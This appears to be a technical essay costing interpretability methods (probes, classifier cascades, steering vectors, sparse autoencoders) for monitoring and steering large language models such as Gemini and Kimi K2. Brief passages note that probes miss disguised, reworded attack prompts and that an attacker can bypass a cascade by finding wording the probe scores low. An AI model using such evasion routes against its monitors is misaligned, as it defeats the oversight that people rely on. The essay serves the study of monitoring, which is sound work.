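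Cunningham and colleagues list the simple probes as using 0.1 percent of the large model's compute, a number they chose for illustration because the real one depends on confidential details of the architecture. On K2, the formula gives 0.00002 percent. They also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier. It performed almost as well as the 25 percent classifier, and on a model with 61 similar layers it would add about 1.6 percent to the compute. For a developer who can spare that much, it is probably a better choice than a probe.

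Kramár and colleagues tested whether probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash could detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since put probes of this kind into its public Gemini products. The researchers report that the probes use less than one ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model classifier. This saving is much smaller than six orders of magnitude, but their probes are also larger than linear ones. Each activation passes through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units, and ten attention heads then combine the results. At K2's width, such a probe would take about 1.5 million FLOP per token, which is a hundred times as much as a linear probe but only 1/45,000 of the forward pass.

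They scored each method by a weighted error rate that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, had an error rate of 2.04 percent, and their chosen probe had one of 2.64 percent. The uncertainty is wide enough to call the two comparable. But on prompts that another model had rewritten to disguise an attack, the probe missed 42 percent and Flash missed 21 percent.

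### Cascades

A cascade combines a probe with a language model. The probe reads everything and passes only some conversations on. If it passes on a fraction f, then

cost per token = cost of the probe + f × cost of the language model

If a probe screens every conversation and passes a fraction f of them to a language model, the total compute is the probe's compute plus f times the compute the language model would need for all the conversations (assuming the ones passed on are of average length). When the probe uses one ten-thousandth of the language model's compute, the total depends almost entirely on f. A more accurate probe that uses ten times as much compute therefore reduces the total if it lowers f by 0.1 percentage points.

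Cunningham and colleagues used one threshold, treating prompts that scored below it as harmless and sending the rest to the large classifier. This cut compute by more than a factor of ten with no significant loss of accuracy. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds, t₀ and t₁. Their cascade accepts prompts that score below t₀, flags those that score above t₁, and sends only those in between to Gemini.

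They set the thresholds on a validation set, where they knew the right answers. They began by sending every example to Gemini and sorted the examples by probe score. Raising t₀ lets the probe clear the lowest-scoring examples, which saves calls to Gemini and changes the total error by a known amount. Lowering t₁ does the same at the top. The two thresholds don't affect each other until they meet, so the search can repeatedly take whichever step adds the least error per call saved. (Because single examples make the error jump around, the procedure first replaces each of the two error curves with its lower convex hull.)

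The probe is right about some examples that Gemini gets wrong, so some steps reduce the error. A cascade of the probe and Flash therefore had a lower test error than Flash alone, at about 1/50 of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

The share of prompts passed to Flash is less clear. Kramár and colleagues give it as 8 percent in their main text and about 3 percent in an appendix, whereas using 1/50 of the compute would imply 2 percent if all prompts were equally long. But the test set mixed short questions with prompts of around 900,000 tokens, and a cascade that passes on mainly short prompts saves more compute than f suggests. The share of tokens passed on is therefore a better basis for estimating how much compute a cascade needs.

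McKenzie and colleagues tried a third rule. They sent the language model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged its scores with the probe's. This typically matched the accuracy of the language model alone with a third to a half of the compute. The reduction is much smaller than Google's or Anthropic's, partly because half the test conversations were high-stakes, whereas in real traffic a probe can easily dismiss most conversations.

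A cascade also lets an attacker bypass the stronger classifier by finding a wording that the probe scores low. Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor McKenzie and colleagues tested their cascades against attackers trying to do this.

### Where the cost comes back

A harmful request of 100 tokens inside a 900,000-token prompt makes up only 1/9,000 of the average activation, and the linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on averages missed 99 percent of such requests. An attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 88 percent. Adding long prompts to its training data reduced this to about 1 percent, but training then took 22 times as much compute.

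The storage formula accounts for most of that increase. At K2's width and 16 bits per number, a 900,000-token prompt produces 13 GB of activations at a single layer, so six prompts nearly fill an 80 GB chip. Kramár and colleagues could not keep their data in accelerator memory and had to build a system to load it in pieces. They then found a solution that took less compute, a probe that calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest one, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the signal. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 3 percent of the long-context attacks.

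To find better probes, Kramár and colleagues trained each type from 100 random starting points and had AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores, generate about 2,500 designs. The design mattered more than the starting point. Keeping the best of 100 starting points cut the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the typical error fell from 6.4 percent for the linear probe to 2.5 percent for the best design. Because they had saved one layer's activations to disk, they could do all these experiments without running Gemini again.

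Training probes on several layers takes no more forward passes than training on one, only more storage and one more regression for each added layer. McKenzie and colleagues kept 414 GB of datasets and activations in cloud storage for less than $10 a month, and training their probes took at most two hours on one GPU. The whole project still used about $7,000 of compute, including failed experiments, relabelling and the language models they compared against.

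Labels can cost almost nothing or be the most expensive part of the work. In *AxBench*, GPT-4o mini wrote each example for less than $0.00006, so 144 examples cost under a cent. This method works when a language model can write convincing examples of the property. For the Gemini probes, cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attack prompts. A probe also learns from any mistakes in its labels, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes".

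Steering takes more compute to tune than probing because the researcher has to see what the model writes. Wu and colleagues generated answers of up to 128 tokens to 10 instructions at 14 steering strengths for each concept and layer. That is up to 17,920 tokens, fewer than the 28,800 assumed above for fitting the vector, but the model has to decode them one at a time. One concept at one layer takes 3 to 15 minutes at the 20 to 100 tokens per second that Desai and colleagues measured for a single conversation. Repeating this at all 61 layers of K2 would take 3 to 15 hours at the same speed, though batching would shorten it considerably. Another language model then has to grade every answer.

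The grading is necessary because steering has side effects. Wu and colleagues found that, for every method they tested, stronger steering made the model worse at following its instructions. Their grades do not measure whether the model also became worse at other tasks, such as arithmetic. Checking that with 10,000 benchmark questions and 1,000-token answers would require generating 10 million tokens for each steering strength, more than 500 times as many as the sweep for one concept.

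Most of this work must be repeated for every new model, because a direction fitted to one model's activations has no meaning in another's. The labelled texts can be reused. A probe needs new forward passes, a new regression and new thresholds, which takes perhaps an afternoon if the software for capturing activations already supports the model. For a steering vector, the sweep over strengths and the tests for side effects must be redone.

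### Whether dictionaries do better

Sparse dictionaries also provide directions for detecting and steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a large set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows. Running one of them can be just as cheap. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, each latent depends only on its own dot product with the activation, so reading one latent takes 2d FLOP. (In a TopK dictionary, which keeps only the k strongest latents, the software has to compute all of them to know which ones survive.)

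The difference in compute between a dictionary and a difference-of-means direction comes from training. Goodfire used 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP on forward passes for a single layer of K2 before any dictionary training began. The same compute would be enough to run the forward passes for about 100,000 difference-of-means directions with 144 examples each. If a researcher can already name a property, a dictionary would be worth the extra compute only if it detected or steered that property better than a direction does.

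Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline made the front page. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and took the activation of the last token at layer 20. For the dictionary-based probes, they passed this activation through a Gemma Scope autoencoder, kept the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They compared these probes with ordinary logistic regression and four other standard classifiers trained on the activation itself.

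To make the comparison fair, the researchers simulated a practitioner who tries every method and keeps the one that scores best on validation data. They then tested whether adding the dictionary-based probes to the options improved the final test score. With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose a dictionary-based probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected these probes to help when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled, because the dictionary's latents are supposed to match meaningful concepts. The probes gave no average improvement in any of these conditions.

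It also transferred worse to new kinds of text. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 on French translations of the texts, because it responded to the English phrase and not to the idea.

Some earlier studies found an advantage for dictionaries, which Kantamneni and colleagues attributed partly to weak baselines. Taking each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text raised the share of datasets on which the dictionary beat last-token probes from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. The share fell to 8.7 percent when they added an attention probe, which also uses every token, to the baselines. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions against explaining every disagreement this way, since the studies also differ in their classifiers, their choice of latents and the part of the model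 from which activations were taken.

*AxBench* covers both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and tested two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model graded the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and the harmonic mean of the three grades gave the steering score. These are the averages over the four layers:

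| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained by backpropagation | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

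For detection, most of the dictionary's deficit came from bad descriptions. Using the 144 labelled examples to pick the latent raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. But someone with those examples could do slightly better by computing a difference of means, which doesn't require a dictionary. The test was also rather easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

Asking the model to mention the concept steered it better than any change to its activations. Among the directions, the linear probe was excellent at detection but nearly useless for steering. A likely reason is that a probe is trained only to tell two classes apart, so its weights can include terms that cancel out background noise, and adding those terms to an activation pushes the model in irrelevant directions. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction for both tasks and came closest to fine-tuning.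 It requires gradients through the frozen model, so each pass over the training examples takes up to 4N FLOP per token instead of 2N, which is still very little compute for 144 examples.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied that *AxBench* had underestimated dictionaries. They matched Gemma Scope latents to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. Steering with these latents scored close to the LoRA result from *AxBench* but below prompting. For most sites, the whole procedure took less than a day on one H100, with 400 answers generated for each latent.

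This shows that some latents steer well when their labels are right, but not that a dictionary will help someone who wants to steer a particular concept, because Jørgensen and Hansen started from all the latents and kept the concepts that fitted best. Their concepts also seem to have been easier. Prompting scored higher on them too, so LoRA might have done the same, but they reused its old score instead of running it again. Their method also needs a large labelled dataset, and avoiding that need is one of the main attractions of a dictionary.

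The other tests from 2026 mostly support the original findings. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations built from known features, so bad labels can't explain its results. Logistic regression identified the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best sparse autoencoder. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

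*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose output directions were frozen, so that training couldn't adapt those directions to the model. Classifiers that used the single best latent were 77 percent accurate with the trained autoencoder and 71 percent with the frozen one. With five latents, the figures were 87 and 78 percent. Training helps, but a large part of an autoencoder's score in such tests comes from having thousands of directions to choose from.

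Newer dictionary designs have not closed the gap so far. The design introduced in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat earlier autoencoders on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, but improved on them only marginally on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. A probe is therefore the better choice at any budget for detecting a property that a researcher can name and find examples of. A prompt is the first thing to try for steering.

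### Properties nobody has labelled

Dictionaries are mainly for finding properties that nobody thought to look for, and none of these comparisons tests that. Probes and difference-of-means vectors need examples of a property, so someone has to think of it first. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that a monitoring system made of probes will miss risks its designers overlooked. Reducing the compute each probe needs doesn't solve this, because additional probes still cover only properties that someone has already thought of.

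*AxBench* itself illustrates this dependence. Wu and colleagues also released training data for 16,000 concepts and fitted a direction to each, producing as many labelled directions as a small dictionary has latents. At their price per example, the texts cost less than $140. But the concepts came from descriptions of Gemma Scope's latents, so finding them had already required a dictionary that took a lot of compute to train.

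Kantamneni and colleagues made two such discoveries while investigating why their dictionary-based probes had failed. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one of the most useful latents responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to notice that the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. A classifier could therefore score well without learning anything about writing style. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong.

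They could reproduce both findings with ordinary logistic regression. To expose the punctuation problem, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checked where it responded most strongly. Researchers should do this with any probe they intend to rely on, and it takes very little compute. But the check can only reveal unexpected behaviour along a direction already fitted to a labelled dataset. A dictionary splits the activation into many latents, some of which may correspond to properties that no labelled dataset covers.

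How often that happens is uncertain. The "living room" latent was narrower than its description, and another latent that reliably picked out Italian places had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors". Jørgensen and Hansen add that a dictionary's list of features is not guaranteed to be complete. A researcher who trains a dictionary to look for unknown problems spends compute to get a long list of candidates, many of them mislabeled, with an unknown number missing.

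## Training a sparse dictionary on one layer

The compute needed to produce such a list depends mostly on how many latents the dictionary has and how many activations it trains on. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, and their design is the easiest to cost. An activation x of width d passes through a dictionary of F latents in two steps:

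z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder W_enc has one row of d weights for each latent. A latent's score is the dot product of its row with x − b, where x is the activation and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is exactly k. The decoder W_dec then multiplies each of the k remaining latents' directions by its score and adds the results to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights to reduce ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction.

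Other designs differ mostly in how they select latents. Early ones used a penalty that pushed all scores towards zero, and Gemma Scope's JumpReLU design learns a separate threshold for each latent. Selection takes very little compute, so the same compute formula applies to all of them.

### The cost formula

The two matrices hold 2dF weights, and a training step takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token. For T activations,

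training compute = 6 × 2dF × T = 12dFT

The formula can be checked against the 45-millisecond Gemma Scope training step, which used 4,096 activations and 131,072 latents on eight chips. The formula gives 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOP for that step, or 64 teraflop/s per chip (a teraflop is 10¹² operations). Lieberum and colleagues report that the chips ran at 50.8 percent of their peak speed, so the peak would be 126 teraflop/s. Google specifies a peak of 123, so the formula is within 3 percent.

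Training this dictionary on 8 billion tokens takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.01 percent of Gemma 2 9B's pre-training compute. Lieberum and colleagues trained their widest dictionaries, with about a million latents, on 16 billion tokens. Training each of those takes 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.16 percent of the pre-training compute.

### When the dictionary costs more than the model

Running the model to produce the activations takes 2N FLOP per token, and training the dictionary on them takes 12dF. The two are equal when

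F = N / (6d)

| | Gemma 2 9B | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (N) | 9.24 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Width (d) | 3,584 | 7,168 |
| Break-even width (F) | 430,000 latents | 758,000 latents |
| Latents per dimension at break-even | 120 | 106 |

The break-even dictionary has a third as many weights as the model uses for each token. In a standard dense transformer, N is about 12Ld², so the break-even dictionary width is about 2Ld and grows with both the model's depth and its width. K2's break-even width is only 1.8 times Gemma's because the formula counts only active parameters.

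Below the break-even width, reducing how much of the model is run saves more compute than speeding up dictionary training. Several common choices lower that width. Six dictionaries at different sparsities can share one set of activations, which lowers the break-even width for each to 72,000 latents on Gemma. A researcher studying a middle layer can also stop the forward pass there.

Replaying stored activations reduces the compute spent on forward passes but not on dictionary training. Koriagin and colleagues give a formula for the ideal saving in total compute. For their narrowest dictionary on Llama-3.1 8B, replay cut storage 64-fold, but the formula gives only a 16-fold cut in total compute. For their widest, an 8-fold cut in storage corresponds to a 2.7-fold cut in total compute.

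If the buffer follows the rule of about 1,200 unique activations per latent, running the model takes 2N × 1,200F FLOP and training the dictionary takes 12dFT. These are equal at T = 200N/d, which doesn't depend on the width F. That is 520 million training activations for Gemma and 910 million for K2, counting repeats. In a longer run, the dictionary takes more compute than the model.

### How error falls with size

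Nobody knows in advance how many latents a layer needs. Gao and colleagues studied this by measuring how reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow, using activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4.

Gao and colleagues tried two ways of deciding how long to train. One was to pick the dictionary size and training length that gave the lowest error for a fixed amount of compute. Except for the smallest dictionaries, this error followed a power law: each doubling of compute reduced the part of the error above a fixed minimum by a roughly constant factor. The other was to train each dictionary until its error stopped falling. They prefer a point between the two. Unlike a language model, which is useful for its predictions, a dictionary is useful for its latents, and a wide dictionary can reach a low error before its latents have settled.

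For dictionaries trained to convergence on GPT-4, they fitted a joint law in F and k:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln F − 0.042 ln k ln F) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average activation. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, in proportion to F^(−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k)). The exponent is −0.16 at k = 32 and −0.22 at k = 128, so extra latents help more when more of them can be active at once. The second term does not depend on F.

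The number of tokens needed for convergence grew as about F^0.65. Since compute is proportional to F × T, it grows as F^1.65. Together the two laws give these figures, with tokens and compute relative to the narrowest dictionary:

| Latents | Error at k = 32 | Error at k = 128 | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 3.9 | 31 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 23 | 3,000 |
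| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 | | |

At k = 128, cutting the reconstruction error from the narrowest dictionary's 34 percent to 23 percent therefore takes 128 times as many latents and 3,000 times as much compute. Raising k from 32 to 128 at the narrowest width reduces the error more than multiplying the latents by eight does, and takes almost no extra compute. But Gao and colleagues found that latents became harder to explain with simple text patterns as k rose, even though some other measures of quality improved.

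The exponent of 0.65 is the weakest part of this calculation. The individual GPT-4 fits were noisy, and Gao and colleagues point out that the trend has to break eventually, because otherwise each latent in a very wide dictionary would get almost no training signal. If total training tokens have to grow in proportion to F, as the number of unique activations did for Koriagin and colleagues, compute grows as F², and the sizes in the table's last row would need 16,000 times the compute instead of 3,000.

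Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes in the GPT-4 family, with k fixed at 32. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added. Training each latent takes only twice as much compute per token on K2 as on Gemma, but matching Gemma's error may take many more latents, so the modest rise in break-even width is only partly reassuring. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to large models, which could need more than 32 active latents to describe a token.

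### Other layers and other budgets

The constants in Gao's law come from one layer of one model, on passages of 64 tokens. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted similar laws to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering the residual stream at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The benefit of extra latents was high at the first layers and low in the middle, then rose to a peak about five-sixths of the way through the model before falling again. The exponent at that peak was within about 0.03 of the value for GPT-4.

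This means Gao and colleagues measured GPT-4 at a depth where extra latents seem to help more than in the middle layers. A researcher who uses their constants to plan a middle-layer dictionary will probably expect too much from extra latents. The Gemma exponents are rough, though. Most layers have dictionaries of only two widths, and the wider ones trained on more tokens, so the fits can't fully separate the effect of width from the effect of longer training.

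In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. With a fixed compute budget, more latents meant fewer training steps, so they varied both and looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best number of latents and the best number of steps each grew as a power law in compute, with latents growing somewhat faster.

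Gao's convergence law also implies that latents grow faster than tokens. If tokens grow as F^0.65, a hundred times more compute allows 16 times as many latents and 6 times as many tokens. The agreement with Templeton and colleagues is loose because they minimised loss at a given budget, and their loss included a sparsity penalty as well as reconstruction error. They used their analysis to choose the number of training steps for their largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents.

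### Dead latents

Many of those 34 million latents did nothing. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Latents trained | Share dead | Latents still active |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The third dictionary had eight times as many latents as the second, but only 4.3 times as many working ones. A dense encoder computes a score for every latent, including dead ones, so the largest dictionary used almost three times as much compute per token for each working latent as it would have if none were dead.

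A latent that is never selected contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the error gives it no gradient and it may stay dead. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 percent of latents die when they took no precautions. To reduce this, they initialized each latent's encoder row to point in the same direction as its decoder column, so that the latent at first responds to the direction it writes. They also added a second objective that trains the strongest dead latents (typically 512) to reconstruct what the active latents missed. This gives dead latents a gradient and adds about 10 percent to the compute.

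With both changes, only 7 percent of the latents in the 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary were dead. That left about 15.6 million working latents, more than the 34-million-latent Claude dictionary had. The models and training methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but preventing dead latents is worth an extra 10 percent of compute.

The definition of "dead" also matters for very wide dictionaries. A latent for something that appears once in 50 million tokens would usually count as dead after 10 million, even if it works perfectly. Over a run of 40 billion tokens, it would activate about 800 times. Anyone looking for rare properties should check a larger sample before discarding latents as dead.

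### Error that more latents may not remove

At k = 128, Gao's law predicts an error of 0.23 for 16 million latents and 0.18 for an unlimited number. About three-quarters of the error at 16 million latents would therefore remain however wide the dictionary became. (The actual 16-million-latent run stopped before convergence for lack of compute, so its error need not match the prediction.)

To test how much the missing part matters, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstructions and ran the remaining layers on them. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pre-training compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2 percent on an older measure, which compares using the reconstructions with setting the activations to zero. Setting them to zero damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction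 scores well by comparison.

The 10 percent figure measures quality, not the compute used to train the dictionary. Ten percent of K2's pre-training compute is 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than the 4.4 × 10²³ that Google used to train Gemma 2 9B. A researcher who explains a behaviour using only the latents may be explaining a noticeably weaker model, and the dictionary doesn't contain whatever produced the difference.

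The missing part could be noise with no structure to learn, or structure that a sparse sum of directions represents badly. Any combination of k fixed directions lies in a flat subspace, so if activations lie on a curved surface, a flat approximation will miss part of it. Zaher and colleagues tested this on 150 artificial surfaces, varying their curvature separately from their intrinsic dimension (the number of independent directions in which a point can move along the surface). In most of them, the dimension largely determined how fast error fell as the dictionary grew. Curvature better predicted the error left at the largest dictionary size, and exactly flat surfaces had almost no error.

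The largest artificial dictionary had only 4,096 latents, so the remaining error might have kept falling slowly with more latents. In Gemma, only six layers allowed an estimate of the minimum error. Within each model, ranking the layers by this minimum gave the same order as ranking them by curvature and dimension, but six layers are too few to establish the cause.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes another way extra latents can be wasted. Some features have several dimensions. The days of the week, for example, could lie around a circle. A dictionary could represent the circle's plane with a few latents, but it can slightly reduce the loss by placing dozens around the circle, each covering a short arc. If the feature is common enough, covering it more finely may reduce the loss more than learning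 a rare new feature.

They model this as a problem of allocating latents. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and spending n latents on a feature reduces its error to n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as

F^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary twice as large would find 62 percent more features. In a simulation where only one feature was multi-dimensional, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

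It is uncertain whether real dictionaries behave this way, but the current evidence is mostly against it. Michaud and colleagues got small values of β when they trained dictionaries on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre. Real features also vary in strength, so their points lie at different distances from the centre. When the researchers added that variation, the dictionaries used about two latents per dimension and then stopped benefiting from more. Latents crowded onto one feature should also point in very similar directions, but only 10 to 100 latents in some of the Gemma Scope dictionaries had a near-duplicate. In the dictionary the researchers examined closely, all the near-duplicates were dead.

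Their estimate of α doesn't settle the question. They infer a value between 0.5 and 0.7 from how often Gemma Scope latents activate, but the slopes they measured, 0.57 to 0.74, correspond to 1 + α in their notation. That would make α negative and put these dictionaries in the harmless case. Latent frequencies may also differ from feature frequencies.

The measured loss of predictive quality in GPT-4 matters more for budgeting than the simulation does. Adding more latents may never produce a faithful replacement for a layer.

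### Skipping the zeros

Of the several ways to reduce the compute needed to train a given dictionary, only sparse kernels leave the result essentially unchanged. The 12dF FLOP per token consist of six matrix products of 2dF each: the encoder's output, the decoder's output, and four gradients. Only k latents are non-zero on each token, often fewer than one in a thousand, so most of the arithmetic is multiplication by zero. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU kernels that skip these multiplications.

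The encoder must still compute every latent's score, because TopK selects the largest from all of them. The total can therefore fall from 12dFT to about 2dFT, a sixfold saving at most. The break-even width rises by the same factor, to N/d, which is 2.6 million latents for Gemma and 4.5 million for K2.

GPUs handle sparse operations less efficiently than dense ones, so the saving in time will be smaller than the saving in FLOP. The implementation can also affect training time more than the formula suggests. Gao and colleagues estimate that a naive implementation would be ten times slower at the largest sizes. They split their 16-million-latent dictionary into 512 parts to fit it in memory, and the GPUs then had to exchange scores to find the top k latents overall.

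### Sending each activation to one expert

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced the encoder's compute too. A Switch SAE divides its F latents among E smaller autoencoders, and a router sends each activation to only one of them. Training compute falls to

12dFT / E

plus a small amount for the router. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often matched the reconstruction error of ordinary ones with about a tenth of the compute.

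Switch SAEs needed more latents to match the error of an ordinary dictionary. The gap at equal width narrowed as dictionaries grew. The higher error is probably due to duplication, since a concept that appears in activations sent to different experts needs a separate latent in each. Between 5 and 10 percent of a Switch SAE's latents had a near-duplicate, compared with almost none in the ordinary dictionary.

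The method also worked better on the residual stream than elsewhere. On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using eight experts reduced the explained variance only from 96.1 to 95.5 percent. When Mudide and colleagues replaced the outputs of GPT-2's second-layer MLP with reconstructions, the ordinary dictionary recovered 89 percent of the performance lost by zeroing those outputs, and the Switch version 70 percent.

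All E experts still have to be stored, so memory for the weights does not fall. The researcher also has more latents to label, and duplicates could complicate steering because changing one copy leaves the others unchanged. Mudide and colleagues did not test this. A Switch SAE looks most useful for a very wide residual-stream dictionary, where compute is the main constraint. Even then, *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that encoding still takes compute because the chosen expert performs a dense projection.

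### Using fewer bits

Lower precision reduces memory use and usually training time, but it doesn't change the FLOP count. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a Goodfire post by chanind-goodfire, compares eleven combinations of precision for the weights, the matrix multiplications and the Adam optimiser's running averages. The main tests used dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B.

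Storing weights at 16 bits and multiplying at 8 bits did almost no harm. Storing the optimiser's averages at 8 bits showed no harm on a standard set of 113 classification tasks, but it made reconstruction 23 times worse on Gemma's sequence-start tokens, which have unusually large activations and were excluded from the training data. With stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small updates are preserved on average, reconstruction on these tokens was only 2.1 times worse, and the run took less than 2 percent longer.

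A researcher who skips special tokens, as with Gemma Scope, would avoid the sequence-start failure. The result is more worrying for monitoring, where unusual inputs are often the ones of interest.

Dictionaries that learn a threshold for each latent had a second problem. With the same settings, the mean number of active latents rose from 17 at full precision to 70 with 8-bit averages, and the change was not visible in the training loss. Keeping the thresholds' averages at full precision seemed to fix this, though only one reduced run supports it.

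For a dictionary of 262,144 latents, using 16-bit weights and 8-bit averages cut memory use from 50 GiB to 22 GiB and made training 1.4 times as fast. Recomputing large intermediate results instead of storing them roughly halves memory use again but makes each step 30 to 40 percent slower. With both techniques, a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents fitted on one 80 GB H100 alongside Gemma 2 2B.

That run processed 4,096 tokens in 0.78 seconds, or about 5,200 tokens per second. If a million-latent dictionary needs 1,200 activations per latent, one pass over them at that rate would take just under three days. The million-latent run lasted only 200 steps, and chanind-goodfire measured quality only up to 524,288 latents, so we know that a dictionary of that size fits on the chip but not whether it would be good.

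### Short fine-tunes

The compute for fine-tuning an existing dictionary follows the same formula with a smaller T. Updating a dictionary on 400 million tokens takes 5 percent as much compute as training it on 8 billion. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned their Gemma 3 dictionaries to adapt them to chat. A short run may mostly adjust existing latents and find few new ones, so fine-tuning suits a small change in the model or the text better than a large one.

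A short fine-tune can also make a compute-heavy training objective practical. Training a dictionary to preserve the model's predictions, rather than to match its activations, targets the loss of quality that Gao and colleagues measured in GPT-4. For a layer halfway through the model, this requires a normal forward pass (2N), a second run of the later layers on the reconstruction (N), and a backward pass through those layers (N).

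On K2, that is 130 billion FLOP per token, about 12 times the compute for training a 131,072-latent dictionary on the same token. Using this objective for all 3 billion of Goodfire's tokens would take 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Using it only for a final 50 million tokens would take 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a fifth as much as the ordinary training. This objective also requires the full model during training, so stored activations alone are not enough. A pilot run should measure how much predictive quality the fine-tune recovers and whether the latents remain as easy to interpret.

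### Dictionaries on the largest models

Published dictionaries on very large open models have been much smaller than those on GPT-4 and Claude. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced two for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. One was trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics, and *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* is the release page for both. The mathematics dictionary has a width of 7,168, four latents per dimension and k = 128, according to the configuration file in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*.

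Goodfire's general dictionary for R1 has 28,672 latents. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so its break-even width, where training the dictionary takes as much compute per token as running the model, is around 860,000 latents. Training this dictionary took about a thirtieth as much compute per token as running R1. Goodfire still found latents for behaviours such as backtracking, and could use some latents to steer the model's reasoning. A narrow dictionary can therefore be useful for a defined subject, although finding some interesting latents is little evidence of how many it missed.

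For Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire trained a dictionary on the 3 billion activations it had collected overnight, and used the dictionary's latents to steer the model in the middle of a chain of thought. Goodfire doesn't report the number of latents or the reconstruction error. By the rule of 1,200 activations per latent, 3 billion activations would be enough for about 2.5 million latents, but this extends the rule to twenty times the largest width that Koriagin and colleagues tested.

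The dictionary size at which training takes as much compute as the harvest can depend on whether compute is measured in GPU time or FLOP. The harvest took 476 GPU-hours because the model ran far below the chips' peak speed. At 0.4 petaflop/s per GPU, dictionary training would take that long only with 2.7 million latents, well above the 758,000 that the formula gives for break-even in FLOP. At 0.15 petaflop/s, the speed of the million-latent run on one H100, it would take that long with about one million.

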